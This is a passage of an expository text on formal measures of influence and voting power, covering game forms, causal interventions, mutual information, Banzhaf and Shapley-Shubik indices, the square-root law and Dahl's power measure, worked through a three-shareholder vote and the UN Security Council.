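# Formal measures of influence over future outcomes

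## What must be fixed before influence can be measured

An agent has influence over an outcome to the extent that the outcome depends on what the agent does. Researchers in several fields have devised formulas to measure this dependence. Political scientists measure the influence of voters to compare constitutions, and statisticians measure the influence of causes to tell strong ones from weak ones. A newer reason comes from AI research. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) argues that avoiding a gradual loss of human control to AI requires tracking the power people still have.

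The formulas measure different things, so a claim that one party has twice the influence of another is ambiguous. It could mean that the result depends on that party's choice twice as often, that a change in its choice shifts the probability of the result by twice as many percentage points, or that it could reach twice as many goals. These measures need not agree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step environments and scored each situation by how much a person could affect there, how much the person's behaviour would reveal about their goal, and how reliably the person could reach a range of goals. The scores correlated, but they agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

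### A vote among three shareholders

Suppose a company has 100 votes. An AI-run investment fund, A, holds 50, and two human shareholders, B and C, hold 49 and 1. A motion needs 51 votes to pass. A cannot pass one alone, and B and C together have only 50 votes, so a motion passes exactly when A and at least one of B and C vote yes.

Share counts are a poor guide to influence over the vote here. B holds 49 times as many votes as C, but the two could swap holdings and the same combinations of shareholders would still win. A holds only one vote more than B, but no motion can pass without A.

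Game theorists call a description of this kind a game form: the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome that follows from every combination of actions, with nothing about what anybody wants. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, credits the explicit concept to Allan Gibbard's work of 1973 and pictures a game form as a matrix. One player gets the rows, and every combination of the other players' actions gets a column. With A in the rows, the shareholder vote looks like this:

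| | B yes, C yes | B yes, C no | B no, C yes | B no, C no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| A no | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Three of the eight cells are passes. The row for A's "no" contains only failures, which in Miller's terms gives A a veto. If the matrix had B in the rows instead, each row would contain both passes and failures.

The matrix alone does not determine how often a motion passes. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules for the EU's Council of Ministers, separates two inputs: the rule, and a probability for every possible pattern of votes. The chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of the winning patterns. The default assumption about behaviour here is that A, B and C each vote by flipping a fair coin, independently. Every cell then has probability 1/8, and a motion passes with probability 3/8. If all three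 shareholders always voted alike, with yes and no equally likely, the same rule would pass half of all motions.

### Five choices behind every score

Calculating an influence score for this example requires five choices: who counts as the agent, which actions the agent can take, which results to distinguish (the outcome partition), how long after the action to measure the result (the horizon), and which alternative to compare the agent's behaviour or presence with (the baseline).

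It is not obvious who the agents are. "A" could stand for the AI system that casts the votes, the firm that operates it, or the investors whose money it manages. B and C could count as one agent, "the humans", with 50 votes and their own veto. A single person may also be the wrong unit. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, models a bus journey in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A Black passenger walks or tries to take the bus. The driver stops or drives past. On board, the passenger yields her seat to a white passenger or refuses, and after a refusal the driver obeys the law or calls the police. Rommeswinkel treats the players as roles, so a score measures how much freedom the institution gave to passengers, and is only weak evidence of how much Rosa Parks had on the day she refused.

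The same journey shows that a measure of influence depends heavily on which actions are listed. The law did not require passengers to yield, and a list of legal actions would leave out two things the driver can do in the model, driving past and calling the police. A list of all possible actions would include the passenger building her own vehicle. Rommeswinkel instead weights actions by how often people in that role chose them. In the shareholder vote, the list has two entries, yes and no. But if A can also offer to buy C's single share, A could get 51 votes and would not need anyone else's. A score based only on the voting rule would therefore understate what A can do.

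An outcome partition can be too coarse or too fine. Many individual votes make no difference if the only results are "pass" and "fail", but every change of vote, including C's, alters the result if the exact tally counts as the result. Rommeswinkel leaves the partition to the analyst's judgement. One analyst may treat arriving late on foot as the same result as arriving on time, and another may treat all the results as alike for the driver, in which case the driver has no measurable control over his outcomes whatever he does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, under a fine partition, an AI assistant that maximises a person's influence over the future in general can prefer an interface with endless irrelevant settings to one that lets the person reach every goal they might have.

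If the motion is to close a factory, the result could be the count that evening, the closure six months later, or the state of the town in twenty years, depending on the horizon. A vote that decides the count may have little effect on the town if the factory was failing anyway. The horizon can also change the scale of the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a fixed window of steps, and the maximum of their information-based influence score rises in proportion to the number of steps, so the ratio of one agent's score over ten steps to another's over twenty is not meaningful. Some goals, such as never entering a particular room, have no result until the window closes.

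Choosing the baseline causes the most trouble. A's yes vote can be compared with A's no vote or with A's absence, but absence is ambiguous. If A leaves with its 50 votes and 51 are still needed, the remaining 50 votes can't pass anything. If the rule is instead a majority of the votes present, B holds 49 of the 50 and decides every outcome.

A baseline must also specify what the other agents do. If B and C have both voted no, A's vote changes nothing; if either has voted yes, A's vote decides the outcome. An analyst can fix the others at their actual votes, average over their possible votes, or let them react. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix the rule by which an AI assistant responds to each situation and vary only the goal the human pursues. An analyst can also change a player's preferences and let the player act on them. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) describes a measure of bargaining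 power by Görlach and Motz that uses this approach. It measures how much the probabilities of the outcomes change when the analyst replaces the player's preferences with others. Görlach and Motz leave the choice of replacements to the researcher and call that part of their definition "intentionally vague". De Luca objects that this only moves the arbitrary choice from actions to preferences, which seems right.

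### What an agent could do and what it did

An agent's potential influence is what it could bring about by choosing differently, while its exercised influence is what its actual choices brought about. If a fund could have blocked a motion but let it pass, its power to block was potential influence that it did not exercise.

In a chapter of *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham 2004), Braham and Manfred Holler argue that power is a potential, whether or not anyone exercises it. The US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto with a two-thirds majority even if no president ever vetoes a bill. Peter Morriss called it the exercise fallacy to conclude from a lack of overrides that Congress lacks this power. A strong dislike doesn't remove a power either. Braham and Holler imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop that holds *Treasure Island* and a recording of Wagner. He will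 always choose *Treasure Island*, but he is still able to play the Wagner. He would lose that option only if his aversion were so severe that he could not choose it under any circumstances, and the analyst should then remove it from the list of actions before measuring anything.

Braham and Holler mainly dispute an argument by Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén about a game with the same winning coalitions as the shareholder vote. Napel and Widgrén suppose that A can give B or C an ultimatum to accept almost none of the spoils or stay out of the winning side. Whichever shareholder A approaches first will accept, because a little is better than nothing. Napel and Widgrén conclude that B and C are more or less powerless, although each can sometimes decide whether the vote passes. Braham and Holler answer that B and C are able to refuse but unwilling to.

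Both sides have a point, because they use the number for different purposes. Predicting how much of the spoils B will take requires knowing preferences, but describing what the rule allows B to do does not. The Montgomery case is a problem for Braham and Holler's position, though. Every Black passenger could refuse to give up a seat, but only a handful of women did, because refusing could lead to arrest and the loss of a job. A measure that counts refusing as an option like any other assigns these passengers more freedom than most people would say they had.

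### Getting one's way by luck

A party can repeatedly get what it wants without having any influence. Braham gives the example of a slave whose preferences always match the master's, and who therefore always succeeds but may have no power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out the standard vocabulary, which comes from the political theorist Brian Barry. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

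A fourth shareholder, D, who has no votes has no influence, but D can still get the result it wants. If D's wishes follow a separate coin flip, this happens half the time. If D always wants what A votes for, it happens 7/8 of the time, because A loses only when it votes yes and both B and C vote no. *Success versus decisiveness* states that the probability of getting the result one voted for equals the probability of being decisive for it plus the probability of getting it without being decisive. When all vote patterns are equally likely, success increases linearly with decisiveness, and the paper says this is why people often treat the two as the same thing. Under other probabilities this linear relation does not hold, as in D's case when its wishes follow A's vote.

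Keith Dowding, building on Barry, defines power as the chance of getting what you want if you act, across all situations that differ from the actual one only in what the other actors prefer. On this view, capitalists owe part of their success to systematic luck, because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain elected politicians simply by carrying on business, since a government's electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave. They argue that chance alone cannot plausibly explain why results consistently match one group's interests. Part of this disagreement is about which actions to count. The pressure on politicians counts as influence if ordinary investment decisions are included, but looks like luck if only deliberate political interventions are.

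### Interventions

A game form has no place for the reasons why votes go together, and a causal model does. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, build one from exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the others. Write 1 for yes and for pass, and 0 for no and for fail. The equation for the motion M is then

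$$M = \min(A, \max(B, C)).$$

An intervention sets a variable X to a value x by replacing the equation for X with that constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The modified equations then determine what follows. The notation do(X = x) distinguishes setting X to x from observing that X equals x.

Suppose that B and C stop flipping their own coins and both copy an adviser, who flips one fair coin. Anyone who sees B vote yes can be certain that C votes yes too, so P(C = 1 | B = 1) = 1. If we force B to vote yes whatever the adviser recommends, C still follows the adviser and votes yes with probability 1/2, so P(C = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 1/2. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) note in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that the two probabilities are equal only when the dependence comes from a direct influence with no common cause behind it. Here the adviser is a common cause, and B has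 no influence on C.

The equations are typically easy to write once the variables are chosen, as Chockler and Halpern remark, but choosing the variables can be hard. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Both throws count as causes of the bottle breaking if the model has variables only for the throws and the bottle, but only Suzy's throw counts as a cause if the model also has variables for which rock hits.

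### Entropy and mutual information

The remaining tools measure uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable X is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has 0. The shareholder vote, with probabilities 3/8 and 5/8, has about 0.954 bits, slightly less than a coin because failure is the better bet. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another:

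$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The votes of B and C, who share an adviser, have a mutual information of 1 bit. To an outsider, C's vote is equally likely to go either way until B's vote reveals it. Neither influences the other, so the bit measures only dependence. Mutual information can also miss an influence that exists. Suppose two people each set a switch by a coin flip, and a lamp lights exactly when the switches differ. Each person can always change the lamp, yet one switch alone carries 0 bits about it, because the lamp is on half the time whichever position that switch is in. Janzing and colleagues use this arrangement to show that an influence can vanish when averaged over another cause. For anyone who knows the second switch's position, the first carries the full bit about the lamp.

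Measuring influence in bits also changes what "twice the influence" means. An agent that can reliably pick any one of 4 results controls 2 bits. To control 4 bits, it must be able to reliably pick any one of 16, so doubling the score squares the number of results.

Because mutual information depends on how often each action occurs, Janzing and colleagues interpret it as the factual influence of X on Y when X acts on Y and nothing else links them. They interpret the largest value it could take, if one could choose how often X takes each of its values, as the potential influence. They prefer the factual version, partly because the potential one gives weight to actions that occur rarely or never, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data.

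## Scoring formal decision rights with voting power indices

A voting power index scores the potential influence that a decision rule gives each voter. Calculating one requires the rule and a list of the voters, but no information about their opinions, alliances or skill at arguing. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) recommends the indices for comparing the roles of an institution's members and for working out who gains and loses when the rules change. They do little to help predict a particular vote.

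Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, made the first known attempt to measure voting power. He expected each state's representatives to vote as a bloc and feared that the large states would have too much power. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, credit him with seeing that votes and power differ, but say he had no grounds for complaint, because under bloc voting each state's power in the House would have been almost exactly proportional to its number of representatives.

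### Counting pivotal positions

To score the shareholder vote, an analyst first lists the winning coalitions, the groups whose yes votes are enough to pass a motion. These are AB, AC and ABC. The analyst then takes one voter at a time and goes through every way the others could vote. The voter is pivotal in each case where the motion would pass with their yes and fail with their no.

B and C can vote in four ways between them. A is pivotal in three of these, because its vote decides the outcome unless B and C both vote no. B is pivotal in only one of the four ways A and C can vote, when A votes yes and C votes no. Whatever B does, the motion fails if A votes no and passes if A and C both vote yes. C is in the same position as B.

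A voter's absolute Banzhaf index is the share of possible combinations of the other voters' votes in which that voter is pivotal. A therefore scores 3/4, and B and C score 1/4 each, even though B has 49 votes and C has one.

In general, let v(S) be 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses. With n voters, the absolute Banzhaf index of voter i is

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

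The sum runs over all coalitions S without i, and the bracket equals 1 when i is pivotal and 0 otherwise. If every voter flips a fair coin, ψ is the probability that i is pivotal. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses a voter's power as the probability of a result if the voter votes yes minus its probability if the voter votes no, which makes the score an average causal effect.

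The number of possible coalitions doubles with every added voter, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Napel describes two shortcuts. One groups coalitions by their total votes and checks each group at once, which works well when many coalitions have the same total. The other draws a random sample of coalitions and estimates the share in which each voter is pivotal.

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, introduced the measure in 1946 while considering how the new United Nations should vote, but hardly anyone noticed. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in legislatures. He counted each voter's pivotal positions and compared voters by the ratio of their counts. The sociologist James Coleman then developed closely related measures, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's work. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*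 (Coleman, 1968) first presented these measures as a RAND paper, though most authors cite the 1971 version.

Coleman measured separately how easily a group can act, how well a member can stop it from acting, and how well a member can get it to act. The shareholders' power to act is the chance that a motion passes, which is 3/8. A's power to prevent action is the share of passing patterns in which A could defeat the motion by switching its vote. This is 1, because A has a veto. A's power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns in which A could rescue the motion by switching its vote, which is 3/5. B and C each score 1/3 for preventing action and 1/5 for initiating it. Readers can't tell from A's Banzhaf score of 3/4 alone that A can always block a motion but can't always get one passed.

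Many authors rescale the Banzhaf index so that all scores sum to 1, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 here. People make mistakes when they use the rescaled version to compare two rules. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of a committee in which three members have one vote each, a fourth has none, and a motion needs three votes. Each voting member has an absolute score of 1/4 and a rescaled score of 1/3. If the fourth member gets a vote too, the original three each gain influence, because they no longer need both of the others. Their absolute scores rise to 3/8, but their rescaled scores fall to 1/4 because these measure each member's share of the total.

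After rescaling, a voter who takes over another voter's votes can appear to lose power. In another of their examples, a voter with 6 of 16 votes annexes one more. The voter's absolute score rises from 33/64 to 34/64, but the rescaled score falls from about 0.478 to 0.472. Felsenthal and Machover once rejected the index because of this paradox, but later concluded that the mistake was treating a share of a changing total as an amount of power.

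### Counting orderings

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) presents an index based on the orders in which voters can join a coalition. Suppose the shareholders declare their support one at a time. The pivotal shareholder is the one whose support first makes the coalition large enough to win. If A comes first, whoever comes second is pivotal. If B or C comes first, A is pivotal, whether it comes second or third. A is therefore pivotal in four of the six orderings, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley-Shubik scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

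The general formula uses the same bracket as the Banzhaf index but weights each coalition differently:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where s is the number of voters in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. It is largest for very small and very large coalitions, because there are few of them and each therefore appears in more orderings. With five voters, a coalition of nobody or of all four others gets a weight of 1/5, and a coalition of two gets 1/30.

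| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes held | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Rescaled Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The order in which voters join matters partly because of bargaining. Napel explains that if the most enthusiastic voters join first, the pivotal voter is the least enthusiastic one whose support the motion needs, and is therefore the most likely to win concessions over its details.

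Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of dividing up power would be inconsistent. They argued that an alternative would break either symmetry, which requires equal scores for members in equal positions, or additivity, which concerns committees made of independent parts. Felsenthal and Machover reject the claim because the proof covers a much larger class of games than voting rules and fails for voting rules alone. Pradeep Dubey repaired the proof in 1975 with a different condition, but Felsenthal and Machover see no compelling reason for a measure of voting power to meet it.

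Napel notes that the two indices always rank voters in the same order when the rule consists of voting weights and a quota. But the size of the gaps between voters' scores can differ enormously between the two indices.

### The UN Security Council

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten non-permanent ones. In the usual simplified model, a resolution needs nine yes votes, including those of all five permanent members. Napel writes this as a weighted vote with a quota of 39, in which permanent members have 7 votes each and non-permanent members have 1. If one permanent member doesn't vote yes, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes between them.

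A permanent member is pivotal whenever the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten non-permanent members vote yes, which can happen in 848 ways. A non-permanent member is pivotal only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine non-permanent members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways.

| | Permanent member | Non-permanent member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
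| Pivotal positions | 848 | 84 | 10 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 0.052 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 105 |

The gap between the ratios comes from how the indices weight coalitions. The pattern in which all fourteen other members vote yes is one of the 848, so it makes up 1/848 of a permanent member's Banzhaf score. But a member comes last in one of every fifteen orderings, so the same pattern contributes 1/15 to the Shapley-Shubik score, about a third of the total. Non-permanent members get nothing from large coalitions like this, since they are pivotal only as the ninth yes vote.

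The weights correspond to different assumptions about how people vote. The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability of being pivotal if each member decides by a separate fair coin flip. The Shapley-Shubik index is the same probability if each proposal has its own level of appeal p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and every member then votes yes with probability p. At p = 0.9, a permanent member is pivotal about 66% of the time and a non-permanent member about 0.004% of the time, because a popular resolution usually has enough votes to pass unless a permanent member vetoes it.

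Neither ratio describes the real council, because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. If all five abstained, nine non-permanent members could pass a resolution on their own. Felsenthal and Machover found that nearly all writers on voting power had misstated this rule. Both indices can be extended to allow abstention, but Napel points out that this makes the choice of probabilities harder to defend. It isn't obvious that a member should be as likely to abstain as to vote yes.

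### Influencing an outcome and sharing a prize

Felsenthal and Machover trace much of the confusion between the indices to two ideas of power. The first is influence, a voter's ability to affect whether the group adopts a proposal. The second is the share a voter can expect to receive of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence. Shapley and Shubik instead adapted a formula for the value of taking part in a game, and Shapley later wrote of voting games that "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

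Voters' total influence can change with the voting rule, whereas a prize has a fixed total. If three voters have one vote each, each has an absolute Banzhaf score of 1/2 under majority rule but 1/4 under unanimity, because a vote then matters only if both of the others vote yes. The Shapley-Shubik index gives each voter 1/3 under either rule. This is sensible for working out how three equals would split a reward, but it hides the fact that all of them have less influence under unanimity.

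Coleman objected that most group decisions do not involve dividing spoils among the winners. The consequences of a bill or a Security Council resolution also affect the members who voted against it. Felsenthal and Machover add that the prize interpretation presupposes bargaining and binding agreements before the vote. The interpretation therefore makes no sense for a secret ballot, even though voters still have power in one.

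Even for dividing a prize, there is an alternative to the Shapley-Shubik index. Napel recommends the nucleolus, which picks the division that makes the worst-treated coalition as satisfied as possible. For the shareholders, the nucleolus gives A everything. If B received any part of the prize, A and C could form a winning coalition without B and keep that part for themselves, and the same goes for C's share. With the same voting rule, A's expected share is therefore 2/3 under the bargaining theory behind the Shapley-Shubik index and 1 under the one behind the nucleolus.

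If the question is influence over Security Council resolutions, the ratio of 10 seems the better starting point, because a resolution is not a prize for members to divide. The Shapley-Shubik ratio of 105 would still be relevant to influence if members tended to like and dislike the same proposals. Felsenthal and Machover accept this reading of the index, but they object that it assumes voters behave like clones, so the index no longer depends on the voting rule alone.

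### Success, luck and decisiveness

Penrose originally defined a voter's power as the amount by which the probability of being on the winning side exceeds one half. This is exactly half the absolute Banzhaf index when all voters flip independent fair coins. A pivotal voter is always on the winning side. A voter who is not pivotal faces an outcome that the other votes have already settled, and an independent coin flip matches it half the time. The probability of success is therefore

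$$r_i = \psi_i + \frac{1-\psi_i}{2} = \frac{1+\psi_i}{2}.$$

A gets its way in 7/8 of votes, and B and C get theirs in 5/8.

In a 1980 paper, Barry split success into luck and decisiveness. With fair independent votes, luck is 1/2 for everyone and decisiveness is half the absolute Banzhaf index, so A's success of 7/8 consists of 1/2 from luck and 3/8 from decisiveness. If a voter instead counts as decisive whenever they are pivotal, the same 7/8 consists of 1/8 from luck and 3/4 from decisiveness. Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index in the same paper as "a mere gimmick". Felsenthal and Machover note the irony that his own proposal was Penrose's original measure, from which the Banzhaf index can be derived.

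As D's case showed, the link between success and influence breaks when wishes and votes are correlated. It can also break for a shareholder who has votes. If A, B and C always vote alike, B is always on the winning side but is never pivotal, because A and C can pass a motion without B, and B alone cannot save one that they reject. Because B is never pivotal, the formula would predict that B succeeds only half the time.

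### The square-root law

With many equal voters, each one is rarely pivotal. Take an odd number n = 2k + 1 of voters and simple majority rule. A voter is pivotal only if the other 2k split evenly. If they all flip fair coins, the probability of this is

$$\binom{2k}{k}\frac{1}{2^{2k}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi k}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

In an electorate of a million voters, each voter's probability of being pivotal is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. An electorate 100 times as large makes each voter only 10 times less likely to be pivotal.

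Penrose applied this to assemblies whose members each represent a country. A citizen can influence the assembly only by being pivotal at home while the country's delegate is pivotal in the assembly. Citizens therefore have equal influence if each delegate's power is proportional to the square root of the country's population. Penrose concluded that a country of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes as a country of 4 million, rather than a hundred times as many.

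This recommendation assumes that the delegate's votes are a good guide to the delegate's power, but the shareholder example shows that this can be badly wrong. Votes are often a better guide in large assemblies. Under simple majority rule, the ratio of two members' Banzhaf scores approaches the ratio of their votes as more members join, provided that no member keeps a large share of the votes and the weights follow a regular pattern. Napel gives the exception of a member with 51% of the votes, who decides everything alone however many others divide the remaining 49%.

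The coin flips are a much bigger problem. If each voter independently votes yes with probability p, the probability of an even split becomes

$$\binom{2k}{k}p^k(1-p)^k \approx \left[4p(1-p)\right]^k\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to the square-root law. A lean of one percentage point, to p = 0.51, lowers the bracket only to 0.9996, but with a million voters the formula raises it to the power of 500,000. The probability of being pivotal then drops from 0.0008 to about 1 in 10⁹⁰.

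Nobody knows the lean that precisely before an election. If p could be a few points above or below one half, say with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each of a million voters has a probability of about 0.000008 of being pivotal, a hundredth of what the square-root law implies. The probability also falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, because uncertainty about the vote share no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

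### Testing the law against elections

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the square-root law against real election results in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If people voted by independent coin flips, the typical percentage margin between two parties would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, so large elections would be much closer than small ones. The paper fitted a curve proportional to n^α, where n is the number of voters, to the margins in each US state in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The best-fitting α was −0.16. The square-root law predicts −0.5, and a margin that doesn't depend on the number of voters would give 0.

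They repeated the test with both chambers of US state legislatures, the US House from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and the overall pattern was consistent with an exponent of about −0.1. The probability of being pivotal is therefore almost inversely proportional to the number of voters, so giving jurisdictions votes in proportion to population is roughly fair. Square-root weights would give people in large jurisdictions too little voting power.

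Real elections depart from the square-root law because voters respond to the same recessions and scandals. A simulation by Gelman and colleagues strongly supports this explanation. They took presidential votes by congressional district, shifted each year's votes so that the national result was a tie, and then assigned districts to states at random. This removed the national, regional and state swings that push many voters in the same direction. The exponent in the shuffled data was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that the law predicts.

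Defenders reply that the indices measure the power that rules give voters, not how voters behave. Dennis Leech argues that the calculation should count every combination of votes because every voter has the right to choose freely. Coleman likewise said that analysing the power given by the rules is no basis for predicting behaviour, though it is a useful input. Penrose admitted that the assumption of indifferent voters did not fit the facts well, but thought it was useful because representatives' future decisions were hard to predict.

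Gelman and colleagues reply that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, for example by allowing neighbours' votes to be correlated. They do not object to a rule that ignores current party loyalties, but they think it should not ignore a pattern that appears in every voting system they examined.

The reply works for conclusions that follow from the voting rule alone. A voter who is never pivotal has no influence over the vote however people behave, and A has a veto whether or not votes resemble independent coin flips. The reply doesn't work for Penrose's claim that square-root weights give citizens equal influence, because that claim depends on how often an electorate splits evenly, which an argument about voters' rights cannot establish.

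Some evidence for the indices comes from small groups. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which participants controlled blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms, with vote trading as the main political force. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. This result supports using an index for bargaining among a few blocs, but it is little evidence of how close an election with a million voters will be.

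### Whether to include preferences

The election data concern how often voters vote the same way. Napel and Widgrén disagree with Braham and Holler on a separate question, whether a measure of power should include preferences. In 2004, Napel and Widgrén proposed treating power as sensitivity, meaning how much the group's decision would change if one member's preferences changed.

For example, the shareholders might choose the size of a dividend instead of voting on a fixed motion. The current dividend is 0, and each shareholder's favourite level is drawn at random between 0 and 1. Everyone prefers a dividend closer to their favourite. One shareholder proposes a level, and they all vote on it under the usual rule.

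Suppose A makes the proposal. It needs the support of B or C, and each will accept any dividend up to twice their own favourite level, since such a dividend is at least as close to that level as 0 is. A therefore gets exactly the dividend it wants with probability 11/12. In the remaining cases, A proposes the highest dividend that either B or C will accept, so B's preference and C's preference each determine the result with probability 1/24.

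If B makes the proposal instead, it needs only A's support. B gets its favourite level 3/4 of the time, and A's preference sets the limit the remaining 1/4 of the time. C's preference never affects the outcome. The voting rule has not changed, and B and C still have equal Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik scores.

Braham and Holler object that being unwilling is not the same as being unable. This objection has less force here than against a score based on one particular set of wishes, because the calculation averages over every combination of favourite levels. In *Myths and meanings of voting power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) show that a family of "strategic" measures is a natural generalisation of the Banzhaf approach. The assumption that shareholders act on their preferences is still disputed. A could refuse B's proposal in the hope of a better one later, and a measure of ability would have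 to count this option even if A would never use it.

The practical difference may often be modest. In 2011, Napel and Widgrén compared a strategic analysis of EU decision-making with standard index-based studies. According to Napel, they found that the simpler index-based studies could give rather good first approximations. But the error can be large in a small group where one member controls the proposals, as the dividend example shows.

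### Influence that does not run through votes

An analyst can write some powers outside the vote into the voting rule. If a chair must agree before any motion goes to the shareholders, the analyst can add the chair as another voter with a veto. If independent fair coin flips decide each vote, the chair and A are each pivotal with probability 3/8, and B and C each with probability 1/8. The power to choose what a motion contains is harder to represent, because a list of winning coalitions for "yes" and "no" doesn't include the proposals that never reached the ballot.

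Persuasion can give influence to someone with no formal power. Suppose B and C again copy the adviser who flips a fair coin. A motion then passes exactly when the adviser recommends yes and A votes yes. The adviser's recommendation changes the result half the time, which is twice B's Banzhaf score, but the adviser scores 0 because it has no votes. If the adviser instead recommends whatever A wants, A wins every vote, but its Banzhaf score is still 3/4.

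Controlling information has a similar effect, even when no one openly advises the voters. Suppose the motion is to close a factory, and the managers leave its recent profits out of their report. B and C might vote for a closure that they would have rejected after reading a full report. Their voting rights, and therefore their scores, are the same in both cases. To measure the managers' influence, an analyst would need to know how B and C would have voted with the full report, and can't work that out from the voting rule.

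## Measuring how much an agent's choices change what happens

An adviser or manager with no vote can still change how other people vote, so a measure of their influence has to be based on behaviour instead of voting rights. *The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measures the amount of power as p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does it if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act.

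In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so his teacher has no power over him by that means. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99%, so the teacher scores 0.98. Scores can also be negative. A father scores −1 if his request to stay home and mow the lawn always makes his son go swimming, when the son would otherwise have stayed home.

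Each score covers one way of acting and one kind of response, and Dahl saw no valid way to combine scores into a total. For example, he could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Saying whether he or the police had more power requires first deciding how to compare exams with parking.

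### Correlation without influence

Dahl, March and Nasatir used this idea to rank 34 US senators who served from 1946 to 1954. Ideally they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it, or did nothing. They had no record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the senators' votes instead.

Votes are recorded only as for or against, so they provide no baseline for how often bills pass when a senator does nothing. Dahl pointed out that this baseline cancels if one adds the effect of working for a bill to the effect of working against it. The sum is the Senate's chance of passing bills the senator favours minus its chance of passing bills the senator opposes. The drawback is that a senator who can only block bills may get the same score as one who can only rescue them.

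Using votes as a stand-in created a worse problem. A senator whom Dahl called a "chameleon" takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes the same way. A chameleon who always guesses correctly gets the highest possible score but has no influence. Dahl also described a "satellite", who copies one powerful colleague and therefore ranks as high as that colleague.

D, the shareholder with no votes, can score high by copying A or by predicting results. Suppose D always announces the vote A is about to cast. Motions then pass 3/4 of the time when D says yes and never when D says no, so D scores 3/4, the same as A. If D instead forecasts every result correctly, D scores 1 and outranks A.

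Dahl's remedy was to treat a chameleon as someone who does nothing, but he admitted that researchers would rarely have the observations to identify one. He also required the powerful person's action to come before the response, but this doesn't exclude D, who can announce a forecast before the vote. The difficulty remains because Dahl avoided equating power with causation, to stay out of philosophical disputes about causes.

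### The average causal effect

Replacing observation with intervention removes the chameleon. The average causal effect of a two-valued action X on a two-valued outcome Y is

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) - P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)).$$

Forcing D to announce a yes or a no doesn't change how A, B and C vote, so D's average causal effect is 0. If A is forced to vote yes, a motion has a 3/4 chance of passing, and if A is forced to vote no, the chance is 0, so A's effect is 3/4. If B is forced to vote yes, the motion passes whenever A votes yes, which is half the time. If B is forced to vote no, it passes only when A and C both vote yes, which is a quarter of the time. B's effect is therefore 1/4, and so is C's.

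These numbers equal the absolute Banzhaf scores, and the general proof takes two lines. If the other n − 1 voters flip independent fair coins, each coalition S of them has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ whichever way voter i has to vote. Hence

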